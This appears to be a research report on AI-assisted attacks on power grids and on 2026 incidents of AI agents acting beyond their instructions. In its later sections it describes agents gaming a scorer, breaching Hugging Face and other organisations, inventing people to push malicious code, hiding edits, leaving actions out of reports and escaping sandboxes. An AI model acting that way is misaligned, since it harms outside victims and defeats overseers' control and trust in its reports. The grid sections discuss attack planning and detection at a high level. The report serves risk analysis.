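Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) came closer to real hardware in *GridStratLLM*. Their laboratory in Karlsruhe has industrial controllers for a solar plant, a wind plant and a battery, connected to a simulation of the energy process and to commercial control-room software. Four language models planned 436 attacks on this setup over about 24 hours. For each attack, a program picked an unsafe state at random, and the model decided which signals to falsify, by how much and when. Ordinary software then carried out the plan.

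The attacks achieved what the study calls the targeted impact in 25.9 percent of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38.9 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 53.4 percent for MiniMax M2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.9 and 84.8 percent in two runs. The standard for "impact" was low. Another language model looked at a few seconds of sensor data from before, during and after each attack, and counted the attack as a success if at least one signal seemed to have been changed. An attack could therefore succeed by making a battery's reported charge look slightly wrong, even if the plant stayed far from an unsafe state.

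A commercial network monitor detected 33.1 percent of the attacker's connections on average, and a free one detected about 30 percent. In each of the five runs, the attacker used between 15 and 27 connections, and the commercial monitor caught six to eight of them. A security team may need only one good alert to start looking, so even these detection rates could be enough to expose an attack. But such monitors also raise many false alarms, and the experiment didn't include anyone who had to tell them from real ones.

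The study is weaker evidence about coordination than its title suggests. The models could use up to five attacking programs at once, but they nearly always used one or two, and only one plan used three. Just under half of the attacks involved more than one program. Affecting a large grid by falsifying signals at many small plants would take far more coordination.

Kellerer and Hagenmeyer also assumed that the attacker had already entered the plants, perhaps in person, and gave the models an expert description of the network and its signals. In a real attack, getting in and learning the process would be most of the work. Planning signal changes with this help gets a grade of "tested" because the controllers were real. The experiment did not test whether the models could learn the same information without help, which the researchers list as future work.

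In July, CESER (2026), the US Department of Energy's office for energy security, announced Stormbreaker, a testbed it built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and AI agents in both attacking and defending power systems. Users can change one part of the setup at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the target network, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Both methods would help with problems in the existing tests, since CritBench's scores depended heavily on tools and its best score was close to the maximum. The announcement doesn't include any results for attack or defence.

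### Defenders, alerts and real equipment

AISI's two ranges have no defenders. Nobody investigates strange logins, changes passwords or disconnects a machine, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. In April, AISI wrote that it therefore couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It planned to build ranges with active monitoring and staff who respond in real time.

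Even a small chance of being caught at each step would greatly reduce how often a model finishes an attack. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in the office range has a 5 percent chance of triggering an alert that ends the attack. The chance of getting through all of them unnoticed is 0.95^32, or about 19 percent. A model that finishes 60 percent of its attempts on the undefended range would then finish about 12 percent. The 5 percent figure is invented. The real effect could be smaller, because a model that knew it had to be quiet might behave more carefully, or larger, because one step may involve hundreds of separate actions.

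Defenders also make it harder to try again. On a range that resets after each attempt, an attacker with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. On a real network, a failed first attempt may lead the company to close the hole the attacker came through. An attacker with many possible victims can then try another company, but this helps someone who wants to disrupt any small plant more than someone who wants to black out a particular city.

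Some victims are better defended than others. Security software blocked the attack on the large Polish heat plant, but nobody stopped the intruders at the smaller one before they shut down its turbine. AISI's undefended ranges may resemble the smaller plant's network reasonably well but a national grid operator's network poorly.

Real equipment adds difficulties that a range can't easily reproduce. When an agent commands an emulated breaker to open, the software changes a stored value and the task is complete. A real breaker may be set to local control, so it won't respond to network commands, or it may come from a manufacturer whose devices respond differently. Opening it changes the current in other lines, protection relays react within a fraction of a second, and operators see the effect on their screens. Even the people who attacked Kyiv's grid in 2016 failed to disable its protection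 relays.

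## How large a blackout an AI-assisted attack could cause

The largest grid cyberattack with a published victim count cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours in 2015. Warnings about AI and power grids usually describe much larger blackouts.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has studied how large a blackout attackers using AI would have to cause to do $100 billion of damage through the American grid. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that around 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week. The grid serves over 330 million people, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, so this would be nearly a third of them.

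### Comparing blackouts in person-hours

Multiplying the number of people who lose power by the hours they go without it gives a rough measure of a blackout's size. The attack van der Merwe describes would leave 100 million people without power for 168 hours, or 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack in Ukraine left 225,000 people without power for 6 hours, or 1.35 million person-hours. Van der Merwe's blackout would be about 12,000 times as large, which fits the four orders of magnitude he gives for the gap.

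But a customer is often a household. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes the Ukrainian victims as about 225,000 households, while *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts over 200,000 people. If each customer were a household of 2.5 people, the ratio would fall to about 5,000. But six hours was the longest outage. If the average was three hours, the ratio would rise back to about 10,000.

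Two accidental blackouts lie between these extremes. A blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 affected an estimated 60 million people for roughly ten hours, according to Walter (2026) in *Nine Days From The Dark*. A 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada left about 50 million people without power for two days and cost around $6 billion, according to *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures* (2022). Fortune (2015) reported on a scenario published by the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which hackers cut power to 93 million Americans for about four days.

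| Blackout | Without power | Duration | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (attack) | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | 1.35 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (accident) | 60 million people | About 10 hours | 600 million |
| North America, 2003 (accident) | 50 million people | 2 days | 2.4 billion |
| Lloyd's scenario | 93 million people | About 4 days | 8.9 billion |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million people | About 7 days | 16.8 billion |

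The totals for the accidents are somewhat too high because many people got their power back early. Even so, the Iberian accident was hundreds of times larger than any blackout hackers have caused.

Van der Merwe's figures imply a cost of about $6 per person-hour. Dragos and the consulting firm Brattle Group put the damage from cutting off 100,000 customers at nearly $39 million a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. With 2.5 people per customer, that is a similar $6.50 per person-hour, and a week without power for 100 million people would cost about $109 billion. The 2003 blackout cost only $2.50 per person-hour, in 2003 prices. So $100 billion is a reasonable figure for a blackout of this size, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

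### Restarting a collapsed grid

Attackers could cause a week-long blackout by physically damaging equipment that is hard to replace. Or they could trigger a cascade, in which each failure overloads something else, and then stop the grid from recovering. Van der Merwe examines both routes. The second requires attackers to keep attacking after the blackout starts, because a cascade alone usually leaves most of the equipment intact.

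The Iberian blackout was a cascade of this kind. At 12:33 p.m., Spain lost about 15,000 megawatts of generation within seconds, close to 60 percent of its demand then. Walter notes that the European network of grid operators, in its final report, attributed this to a combination of technical factors and successive disconnections of power stations. To restart a grid, operators begin with stations that need no outside power, such as some hydroelectric dams, and with supplies from neighbouring countries. They use this power to start larger stations, and reconnect customers in blocks so that demand never exceeds supply.

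Power was back across the peninsula by the next day. An attacker who caused the same collapse would have to keep the grid down about 17 times as long to match the GovAI scenario.

Spain's grid operator announced that it had found "no intrusion" only after the power had returned, and even then the prime minister refused to rule out any cause, according to TyN Magazine's *Iberian blackout*. The operators had evidently restarted the grid without waiting for proof that nobody had attacked it. This counts against the idea that fear of hackers would by itself keep a grid switched off for days.

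It is weaker evidence about a real attack, because nobody in Spain was sabotaging the restart. American utilities have at least rehearsed for that. In November 2025 more than 370 organisations took part in an exercise called GridEx, which simulated a hostile state combining hacking with physical damage. The exercise report concentrated on communication and coordination, and Walter points out that it did not estimate how long restoring the power would take.

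Physical damage would last longer because large transformers can take years to replace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). American government researchers showed in 2007 that remote commands could destroy a generator, but they had turned off its protective equipment first. The evidence grade is therefore "tested" for destroying one unprotected generator, but only "argued" for destroying dozens of protected ones.

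### Lloyd's scenario and an objection to it

In *Business Blackout*, a scenario Lloyd's wrote with the University of Cambridge, hackers plant malicious software in power stations in the eastern United States. They damage 50 generators with a combined output of 18,000 megawatts, about 10 percent of capacity. The rest of the grid then collapses, and 15 states and Washington, D.C. lose power. The total cost to the American economy would be $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Insurance Journal. In that version the hackers damage twice as many generators.

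The least costly version of Lloyd's scenario comes to about $27 per person-hour, more than four times the figure implied by GovAI's study. This is partly because Lloyd's also counted indirect effects on the economy over the following five years, which make up about three-quarters of the $544 billion total in the middle version.

Lloyd's gave the attack a "benchmark return period" of one in 200. Fortune describes this as an estimate of how likely the attack is, which would mean a 0.5% chance each year. But one in 200 is also a standard benchmark for the losses an insurer should be able to survive, so the figure may reflect insurance rules more than the likelihood of an attack.

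The scenario's weak point is the length of the blackout. In its middle version, restoring half the power takes up to three days, and restoring 90 percent takes 21 days. Tomes (2024), in *Electric grid cyberattack*, argues that this is far too slow. Generators that shut down to prevent damage are intact, and even the slower kinds can be running again within 18 to 24 hours. If the hackers destroyed 10 percent of capacity, operators could restore about 90 percent of service within a day. Tomes calculates that hackers would have to damage around 400 generators, eight times as many as in the scenario, to keep half the region dark for more than a day. He wrote the analysis in a two-week research project and calls it tentative, but the recovery in Iberia supports his argument that power would return sooner than the scenario assumes.

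Even with his correction, the attack would be very costly. Suppose all 93 million people lose power for the first day, and the grid is 10 percent short for the rest of the week, so each person loses power for 2.4 hours a day. That comes to about 3.6 billion person-hours without power, or $21 billion at $6 per person-hour.

Tomes thinks a different attack is more likely to reach $100 billion. The attackers would use a few hijacked generators to destabilise the grid, wait for the operators to restore most of the power, and then do it again. After the second collapse, the authorities might refuse to reconnect anything until investigators had searched every site. He compares this with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. The criminals encrypted only the company's office computers, but the company shut its fuel pipeline for six days because it was unsure how far into its systems they had got.

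The comparison shows that caution can cause more disruption than the attack itself. But a government with tens of millions of people without power would be under much more pressure to restart than a fuel company was, and Spain's operators did not delay restarting. Tomes put the chance of a successful attack on this scale at between 0.1 and 1 percent a year, which he called a subjective guess. He was writing in 2024, about much weaker AI models than those of 2026.

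### Why $10 billion may be a better threshold

AI companies' safety rules often set a capability threshold at which the company must add safeguards. Van der Merwe thinks the $100 billion grid attack is a poor basis for such a threshold if the safeguards are costly and specific to that attack.

One reason is that an AI system that could take an attacker with little skill all the way to a $100 billion blackout would have to be extraordinarily capable. He expects that such a system would already pose more serious risks in other areas, so a company that waited for this sign would act too late.

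The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. AI could make it easier, but outside a war these states have to expect retaliation or escalation, so it is unclear how much AI would raise the risk. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorists may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are harder to hold accountable.

Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could make attackers harder to trace. That might embolden a state to attack, but a campaign against hundreds of sites would leave investigators a lot of evidence. The victim might also retaliate on suspicion alone, so an attacker could not rely on anonymity for protection.

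Van der Merwe thinks attacks that cause $10 billion in damage are "qualitatively easier". At $6 per person-hour, that is about 10 million people without power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. Attackers who could trigger a large enough cascade might not have to sustain it. These figures assume that every hour without power costs the same, which is only roughly true, since a hospital can run on its generator more easily on the first day than on the seventh.

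Even an attack that did $10 billion in damage would only roughly match NotPetya, potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, according to Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, and it spread by itself through companies around the world. No attack on a power grid has done nearly as much damage.

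Some estimates of smaller grid attacks fall in this range. The security firm Centrii modelled attacks on the large batteries that help to balance grids. According to Batteries International, it found that compromising around 400 units in Britain, or 29 percent of capacity, could black out the whole country and cost £2 billion to £10 billion. A similar attack in Texas could cost $12 billion to $65 billion. Centrii sells security, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, and results like these depend heavily on the model. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University say that studies of grid attacks often use outdated or invented networks that are less resilient than real ones, and simulate reserves and emergency disconnections in different ways, so their results conflict.

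### Putting a number on AI's contribution

None of this shows how much AI adds to the risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate that for nine kinds of cyberattack, each with its own model. One of the two grid models covers an attack on a utility with about 500,000 customers, and the other covers an attack that leaves about 1 million without power. Both attacks are far smaller than the GovAI scenario, since even a week without power for 1 million people would be 1 percent of it.

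Each model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, five groups each try to attack a utility once every five years. Each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and a successful attack does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is 5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. If AI doubled the number of groups, doubled how often they try and tripled their chance of success, the expected damage would rise 12-fold to $120 million a year, even though no single change is dramatic.

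The researchers first used past attacks and threat reports to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that reached a given score on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine risk models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight, language models gave the estimates, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

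In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time already raised the expected damage. It rose further for a system that could solve every task in both tests. Across the models, AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Errors in the four factors multiply, so if each factor could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 81. The simulated experts also predicted less added risk than the human experts and were more confident. The gap was largest on the hardest tasks, which matter most for a grid.

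The hacking tests measure skills such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, but not whether a system can learn how a substation works or keep access to a hundred sites at once. A perfect score would therefore show little about the limit that van der Merwe considers most important.

Surveys give higher probabilities, but for a much broader category. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that a survey of 272 experts put the chance of AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons causing mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030 at 21 percent. People can understand such a question very differently. One participant in the survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wrote that attacks involving AI already cost more than a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. Anyone who adds up the losses from thousands of frauds and break-ins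 in this way can expect a catastrophe without expecting a large blackout.

### Whether many agents could do the coordinating

Van der Merwe concluded that the main limit on the $100 billion attack is the operational capacity to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. He found no single narrow technical obstacle. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid took 20 people and months of preparation. If each new target needed five people for six months, 50 targets would take 125 person-years of skilled work.

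AI agents could change this, because a developer with one capable agent can run hundreds of copies. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI programs could tirelessly search for weaknesses, adapt to defences and attack many targets at once. Many sites also use the same equipment. Tomes notes that a method for breaking into one generator's controls may work on others, so breaking into 50 takes less than 50 times the effort.

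Attackers have already hit many small targets at once. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers used flaws in internet-connected refrigeration controllers to heat food cabinets in hundreds of French supermarkets, some to 50 degrees Celsius. Around July, attackers hit more than 30 American water utilities in a coordinated campaign, Zorz reports. There is no confirmed evidence that AI played a part in the French attack, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. The French attack shows that attackers don't need a separate team for each site when the equipment is similar and exposed.

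Hackers may already have done some of the slow early work. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, McDonnell (2026) reports that Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior American energy official, thinks hackers have probably entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and are waiting. He worries most about small utilities where one person looks after all the computers.

Agents could also shorten preparation, giving defenders fewer chances to notice the campaign. Suppose attackers need access to 50 sites at the same time, each site has a 2 percent chance of discovering them in any month, and one discovery leads every other site to search its network and find them too. If the attackers have to stay hidden for six months, their chance of going undetected is 0.98^300, or about 0.2 percent. If agents cut the wait to one month, the chance rises to 0.98^50, or about 36 percent.

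The 2 percent figure is invented, and the assumption about warnings favours the defenders. Knake wrote in a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations that efforts to let one company's discovery protect the whole industry were "in their infancy". But copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes, so once one company recognises the pattern, others know what to look for.

Attackers would find it harder to learn the details of each site. A language model that has read every public manual for a relay still won't know which breaker feeds the hospital, or that a technician rewired a cabinet last spring. Agents would have to learn such things from inside each network. The models in the Karlsruhe experiment started with such knowledge and had only three plants to attack, but they still coordinated very little.

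Recovery crews are the other obstacle, and they affect the two GovAI thresholds differently. If a company has 25 crews and each takes an hour to restore a substation, attackers would have to switch off 425 substations to keep the crews busy through a 17-hour blackout, and 4,200 to keep them busy around the clock for a week. Attackers could not easily do this by hitting the same substations repeatedly, because a crew that restores a substation by hand can also disconnect it from the network, so that no agent can send it commands.

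*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and warns that grids may lose some of their resilience as companies put AI into more critical systems. Spreading generation over many small sites could help. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, expects this to multiply the number of targets an attacker must disrupt. But it only helps if one attack can't disrupt many sites at once, and thousands of solar inverters that take updates from one manufacturer are closer to a single target.

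AI agents therefore seem likely to remove the shortage of skilled attackers before they remove the need to know each site or stop crews from undoing the damage. So the most plausible route to a $10 billion blackout is a large attack on exposed equipment that is the same at many sites. The $10 billion blackout and the week-long one are both still graded "argued", but the week-long one depends on more steps that nobody has demonstrated, especially keeping a grid down while thousands of people try to restart it.

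## AI agents that acted beyond their instructions

In the attacks described so far, people picked the victims. In 2026, several organisations reported attacks that nobody had ordered, most by AI agents under test. These cases are relevant to the strong form of the three claims because nobody was steering the agents when they attacked.

An unsanctioned action is one that an AI agent's operators neither instructed nor permitted. Researchers had staged such actions before, as when GPT-4 traded on an insider tip in a simulation, but the 2026 cases involved real companies and people. On 16 October, three American agencies named serious unsanctioned actions "control incidents", excluding those directed by an attacker, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

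An agent can take an unauthorized action while still pursuing the goal it was given. For example, someone sent out for milk might find the shop shut and break a window to get the milk. This is the third grade on the independence scale, where the agent chooses the means to a given goal.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. To pass an exercise, an agent had to retrieve a hidden code by exploiting a particular flaw. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

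The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

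OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. By 19 July they had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face already had.

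Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

The evidence grade for the breach is "confirmed" because the victim detected it independently, OpenAI admitted it and outside researchers examined the records. The researchers' check was limited, however, because OpenAI supplied the records, set the scope and could remove confidential details from the published report.

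### Why the agents attacked

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators could read it. The text is much better evidence of why a model acted than the attack alone, though it is an imperfect guide.

Many of the exercises were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent can't be solved in the intended way, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model OpenAI had tested. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the exercise. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the flag. They began looking for a way to fool that check, and attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it.

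OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flag, so the attack gained them nothing. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in its technical report that the group "successfully completed its objectives". The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems, but METR found no sign that they learned how to beat the scorer in general.

METR used a language model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. Most agents gave several reasons.

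| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or reach it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software under attack in the exercise | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The exact counts may be unreliable because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it reviewed, so it may have described their motives too favorably.

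A simpler statistic supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Agents with hard exercises also worked for longer and had more time to find the board, but a gap this large strongly suggests that being stuck prompted their behavior.

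Training probably made cheating more likely. OpenAI found that one agent had broken into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, suggested in September that rewarded cheating may have contributed to the attack, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Rewarded cheating is also the mechanism in Colonel Hamilton's story about the drone and the communication tower, although the events in that story did not happen.

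The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would mean deceiving a real person. Most carried on. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then added that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing it too. METR searched all the records and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

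Nothing suggests that the agents set out to do damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The independence grade is "chooses the means to a given goal", because OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing the test and they decided on their own to attack Hugging Face to achieve it.

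### How hundreds of agents divided the work

The message board started when one stuck agent asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Days earlier, OpenAI had wiped a previous board when it rebuilt the service the agents were misusing, but the people in charge of the response hadn't understood what the board was for.

Agents soon began to specialise. Some searched for credentials, others looked for weaknesses, and a few assigned work. One of these coordinators sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that could be traced back to it. Agents also invented rules for shared equipment, such as announcing a "hold" so that nobody else would change it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some started digitally signing messages to prove who had written them.

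Many agents put their own exercises at risk to help the other agents. In some experiments, an agent had to break something it needed or end its run early so that the others could learn from the result. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

The agents also made many mistakes in coordinating. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Others ignored holds or overwrote one another's work. When their test machines kept restarting, agents confidently predicted the next restart and got it wrong. They also trusted one another too readily. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission, although no person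 had given any.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at once. The investigators couldn't establish why. Activity fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. It may have fallen because the group depended heavily on its coordinators, or because the group had lost too many members.

### AISI's 122 runs

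Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, AISI found that agents in one of its tests had gone after real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge on a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had to complete a task such as finding protected data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

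In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people by tampering with software they use. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

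The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. The evidence grade is "used". There is some outside support, because the hosting site GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its rules.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference may mean that Mythos 5 is more prone to such actions, but the runs weren't independent. Some agents left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so one bad run could lead to others. The figures also aren't failure rates for commercial products, because AISI had removed the filters that those products come with.

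AISI believes the agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete without going outside the exercise. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they thought the scenario was fictional. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. The independence grade is again "chooses the means to a given goal".

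### The three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In six of those runs, Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that there were three victims and that four of the six runs affected the same one.

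Claude models breached three organizations during "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to find hidden data on a practice target. A testing environment had been set up wrongly. The earliest breaches dated from April, and two of the three organizations had not noticed that they had been breached, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The evidence grade is "used", based on Anthropic's account.

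Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, far below AISI's ten in 122. But AISI gave every agent open internet access, while Anthropic's total covers any run in which Claude might have got online. The motive is also harder to judge than in the Hugging Face case, because an agent ordered to break into a practice target may attack a real system after mistaking it for the target. This would still be an unsanctioned action at the third independence grade, but closer to a mistake than to disobedience.

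### Cases found months later

*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports further cases, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, and submitted a federal form after being told not to. The form is the clearest breach, because the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction. These cases also belong at the third grade, because an agent that breaks a rule in the course of its work is still choosing the means.

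A week later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, all from June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to find or disclose them. A fifth followed in November. The table gives details from Financiarul, Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

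| What the agent was doing | What it did without permission | Independence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a program on a test network for a cryptocurrency | Spent test coins from someone else's wallet and left this out of its report | Chooses the means |
| Looking for public information | Changed an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data | Chooses the means |
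| Answering questions that another AI model marked | Got past a block on a government website and took 24 years of data on hospital beds | Chooses the means |
| Working without internet access | Got online, and kept improving its method after the task had ended | Chooses the means, then unclear |
| Continuing after a reset of its context | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but never ran them | Unclear |

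The coins in the first case had no monetary value, so it was less serious than headlines make it sound. The agent's reasoning is more troubling, because it addressed whether using the wallet was ethical and concluded that the owner had effectively abandoned the money.

All of these cases come from AI developers' own records. Cross also cites a survey by the security company Salt Security, in which nearly half of the security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected that an AI agent had taken an unauthorised action in the past year. Because that figure includes suspected cases, it is weak evidence of how often such actions happen in ordinary use.

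### Two readings of the same behaviour

One interpretation is that the agents pursued their assigned task too hard. That would explain why so many of the attackers were stuck on exercises that nobody had solved, and why they worked so hard to fool the scoring program but rarely tried to deceive people at OpenAI. It also fits a later OpenAI experiment. When models were given the instructions and surrounding software that customers get with ChatGPT, their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. If the models had a lasting desire for power, the instructions and software would probably not make so much difference.

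That result, which OpenAI calls preliminary, is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A hundredfold cut would reduce 700 attackers to seven, but seven might have been enough, because a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others then used.

On the other reading, the agents showed the beginnings of power-seeking, gathering access and resources that would help with almost any goal. Two-thirds of the sampled attackers gave shared infrastructure or credentials as a reason. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access for the group. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. In another of the June cases, the agent that entered an organisation's internal system kept its access after its changes had been undone.

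According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell calls such events a "significant loss of control" and says the agents took over a large part of OpenAI. OpenAI's account supports a narrower claim, about one research cluster. Losing control of an agent also doesn't show what its goal was, since a car with failed brakes is out of control without having a goal.

The first reading fits most of the evidence better. The agents' written reasoning was nearly always connected to the test, and the clearest signs of power-seeking could also come from a stuck agent looking for a password that might help. The fourth and fifth cases in the table fit this reading less well. Improving a way onto the internet can't help with a task that is over, although a language model may just continue a pattern of work it has already begun. The email scripts, which the agent never used, served no obvious task. Hindustan Times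 quotes OpenAI's guess that they came from training the model to resist hidden malicious instructions, but the company is uncertain.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Both readings predict that a stuck agent will collect credentials, but they differ on what it will do when credentials no longer help. Researchers could put agents in a simulated network, leave credentials within reach and tell half the agents that they have already passed the test. If those agents stop collecting credentials, access was only a means of passing. If they keep collecting credentials, hide them or save them for later, the second reading becomes much more likely.

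The Hugging Face attack didn't test this. The agents had the right flag, but they thought the scorer would reject it, so they didn't consider the task finished.

If an agent gave up a task it could still complete in order to gain more access, that would also be evidence of power-seeking. The agents that sacrificed their own runs are weak examples, because many of them already believed that the scorer would disqualify them and so had little to lose. Other evidence would be an agent copying itself somewhere safe or resisting shutdown for reasons unrelated to its task.

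The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which parts of their training led to the behaviour. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack did not cover either question. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of that attack, so researchers would have to run such tests on its successors.

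### How far this carries over to drones, markets and grids

The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate a hacking attack. Hundreds of them divided up the work over several days without a person in charge. This matters for the largest power grid attacks, because Matthew van der Merwe sees coordination as the main limit on them.

About 700 agents attacked one company, whose servers ran much the same software, so a method that worked on one server could work on the next. A campaign against a power grid would instead have to deal with hundreds of sites that differ from one another. None of the reported agents touched industrial equipment or had to learn what a circuit breaker supplies power to.

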